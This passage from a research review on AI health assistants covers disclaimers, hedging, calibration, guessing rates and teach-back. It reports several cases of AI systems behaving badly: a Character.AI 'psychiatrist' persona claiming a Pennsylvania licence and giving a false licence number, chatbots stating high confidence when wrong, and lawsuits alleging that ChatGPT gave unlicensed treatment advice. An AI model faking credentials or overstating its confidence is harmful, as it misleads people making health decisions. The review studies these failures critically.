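About half of the 41 models gave disclaimers in fewer than 2% of their answers, and Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern by developer or generation. Some models still give disclaimers, but most now seldom mention that they are not doctors and nearly always recommend seeing one. Because that recommendation comes with nearly every answer, people can't tell from it whether they need a doctor. The 85% figure is also uncertain, because a language model did the counting, and the human coders who checked a sample flagged fewer answers and often disagreed with one another.

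Both teams accessed the models through developer APIs, so they missed any notice that an app shows beside the text box. Such a notice may be the only disclaimer many people see.

### What notices do to people's decisions

The most encouraging result for warnings comes from a simulated diagnosis task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), online participants judged whether images of tissue samples showed a fictional disease, with help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one kind of image. In one experiment with 198 people, half first read a single screen warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warned group misclassified about 17% of the images that the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% for the unwarned group. The gap remained after the researchers switched the AI off.

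The wording of a warning also matters. In another of their experiments, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read the equivalent statement that 80% were correct. The first group made mistakes on 13% of the critical images, the second on 20%, and people who had read neither statement on 29%. A developer who has measured an assistant's accuracy should probably state how often it is wrong rather than how often it is right.

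Two features of this work matter, though, when deciding whether to put such a screen in a health app. Warned participants still made more errors than people who did the task without AI. They also had a clear visual rule for sorting the images and made almost no mistakes on the easier ones, so the warning only had to make them look for themselves. A parent cannot find the right answer just by looking at a feverish child.

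Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether a fixed disclaimer helps people judge an AI's advice. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many beans or candies were in a jar. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad. For one group, the advice always ended with a reminder to verify it, because the model might not know the person's full situation. This group was better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice on the logic questions, but not on the jar estimates.

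One possible reason is that people can check an argument by rereading it, but can't count beans they can't see. If so, many health questions are more like the jar of beans, because people can't easily check the answers themselves. A reminder to "verify this information" is of little use to someone who has no way to do so, and people with the fewest other sources of advice are the most likely to be in that position.

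Each participant in that experiment answered only four questions, so it could not show what happens when people see the same line every day. Bo and colleagues expect the line's effect to wear off, as people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. This *habituation* is the most common objection to standing disclaimers, and a sensible one, but there is little direct evidence of it with AI health advice. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages on finance, medicine and AI, and found that the position and prominence of a disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people felt it had influenced them. These ratings are doubtful, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who had seen one in bold. Some participants took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one reported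 more confidence in the AI because of them, but the sample is too small to show how common this is.

Explanations have a mixed record too. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 36 Estonian high school students solved eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong for four of them. Half of the students had first spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well.

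| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full explanation | 63% | 49% | 14 points |
| Read a short introduction only | 81% | 56% | 25 points |

The drop in right advice followed was statistically significant, while the smaller drop in wrong advice followed could easily be due to chance. The students who had read the explanation also did worse on the measure of discrimination used earlier, shown in the last column. There were too few students to conclude that explanations do harm, but this one plainly did not have the intended effect. This is perhaps unsurprising, because knowing that a program predicts the next word does not help a student tell which puzzles it has got wrong. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports a better result from a two-hour workshop, after which 13- to 15-year-olds judged and used AI answers better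 in a science task, but few people will attend a workshop before asking an assistant about a health problem.

An Australian trial is the closest match to scientific reframing, and its result is more promising. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) analyzed responses from 592 adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT. Some saw a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, some saw a set of images, and a control group saw neither. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to ask ChatGPT in various situations. For riskier questions, the kind that usually need a clinician's judgment, the average was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images, and 3.12 in the control group, according to the trial's preprint. For less risky questions, the groups did not differ.

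People became more careful where care was most needed and carried on as before elsewhere, a selective effect that a general warning cannot be expected to produce. They did so without university degrees, which matters because education strongly predicted whether people misunderstood in the reframing trial. But the researchers measured what people intended to do, and deciding not to ask is different from rejecting a wrong answer. For someone with no clinic nearby, not asking could even be worse than asking.

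These experiments suggest that a notice helps when people can use it to distinguish one question or answer from another, and that a description of the technology does not give them enough information to do so. This is a guess from a handful of studies that differ in many other ways. No one seems to have compared a disclaimer with an explanation of the same limit among people asking about their own health.

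### Whom the disclaimer serves

One argument for disclaimers is that people are entitled to know whether a person or a program is advising them about their health, even if knowing changes nothing they do. Trial participants are similarly entitled to know that they are in a trial. Many users are also new, and a disclaimer that an experienced user skips may be news to them. Sharma and colleagues would make disclaimers compulsory in every medical answer, with wording that depends on how serious the case is.

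Critics reply that disclaimers mostly protect the company. The company gets whatever legal benefit a disclaimer offers even if no one reads it, so it has little reason to find out whether disclaimers work. A lawsuit in Pennsylvania lends some support to this criticism.

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service where users create characters for others to chat with. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1, describes how a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told it that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time, and it mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess if medication might help, and it replied, "Well technically, I could.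 It's within my remit as a Doctor." When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there and gave a false license number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

According to the law firm Dechert's summary, the company's defense is that the characters are fictional and meant for role-play, and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. But a user who asks a character about its license and gets a number sees two conflicting statements. The user can understandably believe the false license number, because it is a specific answer to their question, while the disclaimer appears in every chat. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that chatbots on five other companion and role-play sites also gave a journalist false Pennsylvania license numbers.

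A disclaimer seems worth showing when someone first uses an assistant for health, because it takes little effort and some people will not already know what it says. The case for repeating it under every answer is much weaker. If the product contradicts the disclaimer, the disclaimer does not solve the problem, and the developer has to fix the product.

### What laws and developers' rules require

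Legislators have mostly tried to keep people from mistaking an AI for a human or a licensed health professional. Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. California has several narrower laws. AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products to use titles or phrases implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human. AB 3030 requires clinics that send patients AI-written messages about their health to disclose that AI wrote them and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message.

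Some states have gone beyond disclosure and banned AI from providing therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Under the Illinois law, signed in August 2025, licensed therapists may use AI for office work but may not let it conduct therapy with clients. Where a ban applies, adding a disclaimer does not exempt a developer from it.

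Pennsylvania is relying on an older law, its Medical Practice Act, which forbids people from practicing medicine, or claiming to be authorized to, without a license. The state argues that the company broke this law by letting a character pose as a licensed doctor. It wants a court order to stop this and, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

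Two suits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raise a harder problem because they concern the advice itself, not a false identity. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* reports a claim that ChatGPT broke California law when it advised a man on treatment for his mental health. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practiced medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. If courts accept these allegations, an assistant that tells everyone it is a program could still break the law by giving detailed treatment advice.

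A developer can comply with all the disclosure laws and still do nothing about misestimation.

Developers also publish rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats needless warnings and disclaimers as a fault. It also tells Claude not to flatter people, to admit uncertainty, and never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. OpenAI's Model Spec has similar rules on flattery and honesty. On medical topics, versions from 2025 tell the model to give useful information without acting as a licensed professional, to keep any disclaimer short, and to recommend a professional where appropriate.

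These rules may partly explain why disclaimers have become so rare in answers from Claude and GPT models, although Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause. If so, the decline is partly deliberate and, on the evidence above, defensible. But a company that drops a poor notice from its answers should still give new users a better one somewhere else.

### A draft opening explanation

An assistant could give the following explanation, in writing or aloud, the first time someone asks it about their health:

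> I'm a computer program, not a doctor or a nurse. I learned from a lot of writing about health, but I can't examine you, and I know only what you tell me. If you leave something out, I may get it wrong and still sound sure. It helps if you tell me everything you've noticed, even if it seems small. No doctor or nurse reads this chat, and nobody will call to check on you. If you get worse, you should get help without waiting for me.

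It has 83 words and takes about half a minute to hear. Like the slideshow, it gives reasons along with the limits, but it also explains what to do about them. The assistant cannot examine anyone, so the person should describe everything, and nobody will follow up, so the person has to act if things get worse. If the first message describes chest pain or a child who will not wake up, the assistant should give emergency advice before this explanation.

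The draft leaves out the company's commercial motives, the nearest counterpart to the slideshow's point about whose needs a trial serves, because a worried parent could do little with that information. It also gives no error rate, because a single figure for all health questions would mislead people. The assistant should instead say how sure it is of a particular answer when it gives that answer. Each developer would also have to check that the draft is true of its own product, because some products accept photographs and in some a clinician does read the conversation.

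Almost everything about the draft is untested. Christopher and colleagues showed that 12 minutes of explanation can change what people believe about clinical trials, but a half-minute explanation of an assistant may change nothing. Even if people understand it, they may not mention more symptoms or seek care sooner, which are the results that matter. It could put off people who have no one else to ask. It might also make people trust the assistant's wrong answers more because it seems admirably frank, as the disclaimers made it seem to some of Todkar's participants. No one knows how often to repeat the explanation, either. Someone who returns six months later with a different illness may need to see it again, but people would probably start skipping it if it appeared every day.

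## Expressing uncertainty inside an answer

If an assistant says how sure it is of each answer, people can check the doubtful ones and act on the rest. This works only if the assistant expresses less confidence in the answers that are more likely to be wrong, and if people understand the hedges and know how to respond to them.

### Three reasons for doubt

When an assistant says "This is probably nothing serious," it could mean that it lacks a fact about the person, that medicine has no settled answer, or that it may have made a mistake. People should respond differently in each case, so the assistant should say which one it means.

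| Reason for doubt | What the assistant could say | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about this person is missing | "I don't know what other medicines you take. Some of them make this one dangerous." | Supply the fact |
| Medicine has not settled the question | "Studies disagree about whether this supplement helps with migraine. A doctor couldn't tell you for sure either." | Stop looking for a definite answer and decide what matters most to them |
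| The model may be wrong | "I'm not sure I have this dose right. Ask a pharmacist before you take any." | Check with someone else |

Vague wording makes it easy to mix up different kinds of uncertainty. A woman who hears "it's hard to say" about a drug may conclude that nobody knows, when the assistant only needed a list of her other medicines. The hedge in GPT-3's answer about lung surgery cast doubt on the result of the operation, not on the model's own advice.

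Missing facts are the easiest of these to fix, because the assistant can ask for them. But general warnings may make people less willing to answer. Zhou and colleagues found that people who had read about the risks of language models were more reluctant to share personal health information with the models. That may be good for their privacy, but it gives the assistant less information to work with.

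### Calibration and the 100 answers

An assistant is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. They call the result the expected calibration error (ECE):

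ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

The vertical bars mean that a gap counts the same whether the assistant was too confident or not confident enough.

In the earlier example, an assistant gave 100 answers, and 10 were wrong. Suppose it was 95% confident in 80 of them, and 78 of those were right (97.5%). It was 70% confident in the other 20, and 12 of those were right (60%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 2.5 and 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 points.

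Another assistant might state 90% confidence in each of the 100 answers. Its ECE would be zero, which is perfect, but nobody could tell from its confidence which 10 answers to doubt. Hedging all 100 in words has the same problem. The assistant with the worse ECE is much more useful if it hedges only the 20 answers it is less sure of.

| | Number of answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
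| Hedges all 100: hedged answers | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Hedges 20: hedged answers | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Hedges 20: unhedged answers | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

Someone who rejected all 20 hedged answers would avoid 8 errors but lose 12 right answers, or 1.5 for each error avoided. Rejecting answers at random would lose nine right answers for each error avoided. Someone who checked the 20 hedged answers instead could keep most of the 12 right ones.

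Researchers use the AUC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The assistant that hedges 20 answers scores 0.83, with ties counted as half.

Real models seem to do slightly worse. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average of 0.79, across 30 combinations of model and task, for one leading method of estimating confidence. In the paper's example, a model with a well-calibrated confidence signal gets 25% of its answers wrong. To bring that down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers too. This is a good reason to hedge a doubtful answer instead of withholding it, provided that people take notice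 of the hedge.

### How people respond to hedges

Microsoft's guidance for designers of AI products recommends hedging in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". It cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which 404 American online workers each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. All participants could look things up. One group had no AI, while the others also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong.

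Some participants saw these answers without hedges, while others saw hedges on half of them. The hedges were either in the first person or in an impersonal form such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate that an answer was wrong.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
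| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. Impersonal hedges produced a 4-point gain that was not significant. However, the difference between the two kinds of hedge was not significant either, so the evidence for preferring the first person is weak. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which could be a drawback if the system is good.

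The drawback of hedging is that people reject some correct answers. In an exploratory analysis, Kim's team compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. The figures below are the shares of participants' final answers that were correct.

| | AI was right, no hedge | AI was right, hedge | AI was wrong, no hedge | AI was wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
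| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. That improves accuracy overall if the AI is wrong half the time, but current assistants are wrong much less often. If people reacted the same way to an assistant that gave 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, first-person hedges on all 100 would cause about three errors for every one they prevented, and impersonal hedges would cause about seven.

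Randomly placed hedges probably helped because they made people look things up. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A person who cannot check an answer would miss most of this benefit.

The wording also affected what people thought caused the uncertainty. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% attributed them to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or that the AI had found conflicting information (51.5% compared with 41.3%). An assistant could therefore say "I'm not sure" when its own limitations make it uncertain and "studies disagree" when the medical evidence is unsettled, and at least some people would notice the difference.

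A model's ordinary explanations may not convey how reliable its answers are, even when its internal confidence is a usable guide. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people each judge 40 answers to exam or trivia questions. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. Participants read the model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance, while the participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60.

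Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy (calibration) and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUC).

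But participants did not answer more questions correctly themselves. When they rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They had learned to doubt the model's answers but did not have better ones, so a hedge on a health answer should come with a next step, such as a question to answer or a person to call.

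More detailed displays of uncertainty have not done better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some people saw no uncertainty information. Others saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, a diagram with an uncertainty number for each step of its reasoning, or red shading on the words with the highest uncertainty.

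The shading made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because a few red words make the rest look reliable. The diagram made them less likely to check the answer elsewhere. The bar and the diagram both lowered people's confidence in their own final answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. This may be partly because the scores came from a real model, and such models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

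These experiments mostly used models from 2023 and 2024, but how people react to the words "I'm not sure" has probably changed less since then than the models have. All of the experiments also used set questions about problems that were not the participants' own, and a parent frightened about her child may react differently from an online worker doing a quiz.

### Words, percentages and counts

Words are easy to say aloud, but people can interpret them in ways a developer would not expect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tests a long list of opening phrases and reports how often people relied on an answer that began with each one. Five of these phrases illustrate the range of results.

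| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's…" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's…" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's…" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's…" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's…" | 88% |

All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences could be chance. Still, people may interpret "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" differently, even though a developer might well treat them as the same. An assistant would do better to use two or three phrases consistently than to vary them for style.

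The same words can also have very different effects in different settings. In Kim's experiment, people still gave the AI's answer about 73% of the time when it began with something like "I'm not sure, but". The full answer and links that followed may have outweighed the hedge, much as longer explanations raised confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. If so, an assistant should put the hedge right next to the doubtful claim and keep the explanation after it short.

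Percentages are more exact only if the model has a meaningful number to give. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research in which models asked to state their confidence gave figures averaging 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Newer models seem to have the same problem. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), chatbots tested on psychiatric emergencies rated their confidence as high nearly every time, including every time they missed an emergency. "I'm 94% sure" sounds as though someone has measured it, so an assistant should not give such figures unless a developer has checked them against real outcomes.

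A number is more useful for a risk that researchers have counted, such as how many people get a side effect from a drug. The assistant could say "a 9% chance" or "9 of every 100 people". Psychologists call counts like the second *natural frequencies*, and their main advantage is that they make several figures easier to combine.

The assistant with 100 answers gets 10% of them wrong, and it hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 13% of its right ones. Few people could work out from these percentages how likely a hedged answer is to be wrong. Expressed as counts, or natural frequencies, 20 of the 100 answers are hedged, and 8 of those 20 are wrong. Medical test results pose the same kind of problem, and research has generally found that natural frequencies help people understand what a positive result means, including people with low *numeracy*, who find numbers hard to use.

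For a single risk, the advantage is less clear, and percentages have done about as well in some trials. Those trials mostly used written material, so they are weak evidence about a figure that someone hears once over the phone. Keeping the bottom number the same throughout does seem sensible. "9 in 100" and "2 in 100" are easy to compare, but someone who hears "1 in 11" and "1 in 50" may think the second risk is larger because 50 is the larger number. It also helps to say how many people do not get the side effect, which is 91 in 100 for the first risk.

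Adding "like you" to "9 of every 100 people" makes the claim stronger, because it implies that the people in the study resembled the person asking. If the study enrolled only adults, the assistant should tell a mother asking about a toddler so, and add that nobody has counted how often the outcome occurs in small children.

Models may also leave out numbers when people need them most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2025 finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. An assistant should not rely on a person's tone alone to decide how much to tell her about a danger, though it may be kind to spare a frightened person a lot of figures.

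### How often current models guess

An assistant can hedge the right answers only if the model can recognize when it does not know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that compares AI models, tests this with factual questions on health, law, business, science and other fields. A model may answer a question or decline to. The company's "hallucination rate" measures how often it guesses wrongly when it does not give a correct answer:

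guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 18 wrong and declines 12, its guessing rate is 60%, because it gave a wrong answer to 18 of the 30 questions it didn't get right. The share of its answers that are wrong is much lower, at 18 of 88, or about 20%.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's models guess far less often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

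A model with a low guessing rate is not necessarily the better one to ask, because the rate does not measure how much the model knows. The benchmark's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so readers can work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
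| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses nearly as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it can answer so many questions correctly that it gets only 12 wrong. Argon gets 2 wrong, but gives no full answer to half of the questions. Which is safer depends on what the person would do without an answer. Users would probably most like to know how often a definite answer is wrong. Leaving out partial answers, the error rate is about 4% for Argon, 7% for Carbon, 13% for Fable 5.2 and 21% for Opus 5.5.

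The trade-off between knowing more and guessing less is not fixed. Carbon answered 10 more questions in 100 correctly than Argon, and got only about 3 more wrong. Nor does guessing always decline with newer models. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, however, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. (Figures from the two versions are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon a rate of 15% on the older one.)

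Readers should not apply these rates directly to health advice. The company removed questions that most models had come to answer correctly, so the remaining ones are harder than most questions people ask about a fever or a rash. The definition also doesn't distinguish hedged answers from flat ones, though "I'm not sure, but I think it's X" is much less dangerous than "It's X". And the test doesn't cover missing facts about a person, so a model that never guessed about pharmacology could still give bad advice to someone who had not mentioned being pregnant.

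The differences are still large enough to matter to a developer. If a model guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer correctly, telling it to "express uncertainty when unsure" may not be enough. The developer would need to check, on real health questions, that the model's hedged answers are wrong more often than its unhedged ones.

### The uncertain part of a reply

The mother in the invented case has asked her assistant, by phone, about her two-year-old's fever. Advice about when to leave for the clinic would come first. The part of the reply that deals with doubt might go like this:

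> Most fevers at this age come from a virus and go away in a few days. I can't tell yet if that's true for your child. Is your child drinking, and does their breathing look normal? Your answers could change what I say. Even a doctor can't be sure on the second day how long a fever will last. I'm also not sure how much fever medicine is right for your child, so you should ask the clinic or a pharmacy before giving any, rather than go by my guess.

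The assistant gives her a reason for each doubt and, where she can do something about it, tells her what to do. It leaves out the usual advice to check the label on the bottle because she reads little. It also gives no percentages, because it has no count of children like hers and "most" is about as much as it can honestly say.

Whether even "most" is accurate depends on where she lives. In an area with malaria, a child with a fever needs a prompt malaria test, and the opening sentence could do harm by leading her to wait. The assistant should find out where she is before reassuring her, because a later hedge may not undo the reassurance.

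The answer should include the sentence about medicine only if the doubt is real. A good model given the child's weight and the strength of the medicine might be able to state the dose with confidence, and adding "I'm not sure" anyway would repeat the problem of hedging all 100 answers. It could also leave the child without relief for the night if the pharmacy is closed.

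## Asking questions and checking understanding when the user reads little

Saying "I'm not sure" does little to help a mother who never mentioned that her child has stopped drinking, or who hung up thinking the advice was to wait. An assistant can reduce both risks by first asking for the facts that could change its advice, then answering in a few plain words, and finally checking what the person understood.

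Asking questions and checking understanding matter more for people with low *health literacy*, who have trouble finding, understanding or using health information. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* cites an estimate that 36% of US adults have limited health literacy. Many of them can read, and they may get through a newspaper easily but still not know whether "twice a day" allows two doses an hour apart.

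### Asking for the facts that matter

People often leave out symptoms in their first message, as Bean's transcripts showed, and Breda's team found that an assistant gets more diagnoses right if it keeps asking questions. There is much less evidence on how to word those questions, so the advice that follows is mostly common sense.

If an assistant asks "Is your child drinking, and does their breathing look normal?", a "yes" could answer either question. Even if it asks only "Is your child drinking?", a mother whose child took one sip at breakfast may say yes. "What has your child had to drink since this morning?" is better, because she has to describe what happened. Asking about things she can see also helps. She may not know the word "lethargic," but she can say whether her child wakes up as easily as usual.

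Every question uses up the user's patience and perhaps phone credit, so the assistant should ask only those whose answers could change its advice. Questions about danger signs should come first, so that if an answer is alarming, the assistant can stop asking and tell the user to get medical care.

Before it answers, the assistant should repeat the main facts back. For example, it could say to a mother, "You said the fever started two days ago, and your child has had one cup of water today. Is that right?" She can then correct anything the assistant misunderstood and add anything she forgot.

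Models may need explicit instructions to ask questions and check understanding. In *DischargeSim* (2025), a test in which models explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients, GPT-5-mini averaged 3.62 across a set of communication strategies but only 3.06 for gathering information.

### What helped research participants understand

The best evidence on explaining medical information and testing whether people understood it comes from research on consent. In *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, Nishimura and colleagues (2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve understanding, all from randomized trials. They could pool 22 of these using the standardized mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations.

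Improved consent forms had the best result, with a difference of 1.73. That is implausibly large for a better form, and the trials' results varied so much that the average means little. Most of the trials used imaginary studies, where the effect was larger than in real ones, and most participants in one trial were medical employees.

Longer discussions seem more likely to help. The review gives their effect as 0.53 in its abstract and 1.03 in its main text, with no explanation for the discrepancy, but either would be a worthwhile gain. Results were also fairly consistent across trials, and the effect was larger in real studies than in hypothetical ones.

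*Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (2020) covers 60 later attempts, this time for consent to surgery and other medical procedures. The table shows how many attempts of each kind produced a statistically significant improvement.

| Kind of help | 2013 review (research) | 2020 review (treatment) |
|---|---|---|
| Better or additional written material | 9 of 22 | 6 of 14 |
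| Video, audio and other multimedia | 5 of 16 | 15 of 27 |
| Interactive digital programs | not a separate group | 11 of 13 |
| Longer discussion | 3 of 6 | not a separate group |
| Testing people, then explaining again | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Interactive help did best in the later review, which is the main reason to think a conversation could work better than a leaflet. But counting significant results ignores effect sizes, and nearly half of the studies in that review had a high risk of bias. All three studies in the last row succeeded, but that is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. Across both reviews, testing people's understanding and then re-explaining worked in four of six attempts.

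The evidence is weaker still for people who read little. Nishimura and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to illiterate or disadvantaged groups, and only 4 of the 52 studies in the 2020 review looked at effects by health literacy. A search for consent studies in people with low literacy, covering 1966 to 2011, found just six, with a total of 1,620 participants. Comprehension was highest in the two studies that had participants explain the information back, and lowest in the two that only made the form easier to read. This comparison is suggestive at best, because only one of the six studies was randomized and each used its own intervention, so the ranking may partly reflect differences between the studies.

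Simplified wording may also fail because it is still too hard to read. In one trial from the 2020 review, Shukla and colleagues (2012) gave some cataract patients an information sheet in addition to the usual conversation. Patients given a sheet at a second-grade reading level scored 10.8 out of 12 on a test, compared with 7.7 for those who had only the conversation. Patients given an eighth-grade sheet scored 9.1, which was not significantly better than conversation alone. The trial had only 100 patients and a high risk of bias, but eighth grade, a common target for health materials, may be too high.

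### Teach-back, step by step

Teach-back means asking people to say in their own words what they have understood, then correcting what they missed. An assistant could do it like this:

1. Give no more than three points, with the most urgent first.
2. Take responsibility for the explanation: "I want to check that I explained this well."
3. Ask an open question about what the person will do, such as "What would make you go to the clinic tonight?"
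4. Confirm what the person got right. Explain anything missing or wrong in new words, because the old ones didn't work.
5. Ask again, but only about the part that was missing.

Asking "Do you understand?" rarely reveals a misunderstanding, because nearly everyone says yes. In *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, a doctor recalls asking a man with diabetes to add metformin to the drug he already took. At his next visit, three months later, the man said the new medicine was fine. He had stopped the old one because he thought metformin was supposed to replace it. Asking him at the first visit which pills he would take the next morning would probably have revealed the mistake at once.

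The same doctor says that teach-back can sound condescending, like "Tell me what I just told you," which is why the second step matters. A person who struggled at school may hear any question as a test and hang up to avoid failing it. Asking a parent what she would tell a relative who is looking after the child should help, since parents have such conversations anyway.

People often get something wrong the first time they explain what they've understood. *Clinical Research in Low-Literacy Populations* reports that, even with a simplified consent process, only about 40% of people explained all eight key points correctly on the first attempt, and better readers did much better. Asking only whether people had any questions would have missed most of these gaps.

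Teach-back checks whether the user understood the advice, but not whether the advice was right. This limitation matters a great deal for overtrust. If the assistant wrongly tells a mother to stay at home, teach-back will make her more likely to remember that and do it. In the earlier example of 100 answers, she would follow more of the 90 right ones and more of the 10 wrong ones. Repeating the facts back before answering can catch an error that started with a misunderstanding, but not one caused by a gap in the model's medical knowledge.

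People can also repeat words without applying them to themselves, as the woman who could define "random" did. A question about what the user will do tonight is harder to answer by rote than one about what the assistant said.

### Trials of AI systems that explain and check

Nishimura and colleagues describe an interactive computer program from 2009 that explained a consent form to people about as well as a human did. Both the program and the human explanation worked better than reading alone for patients with adequate health literacy, though these patients presumably needed the help least.

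*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 newer studies, including randomized trials of ChatGPT. Patients who could ask ChatGPT about coronary angiography, an X-ray test of the heart's arteries, understood the risks better than those who had only a doctor's explanation. In a trial on vasectomy, patients who had used ChatGPT beforehand had appointments about three minutes shorter, and clinicians rated their understanding at 8.8 on average, compared with 6.7 for the other patients. A 2025 trial on knee replacement found less anxiety and more satisfaction.

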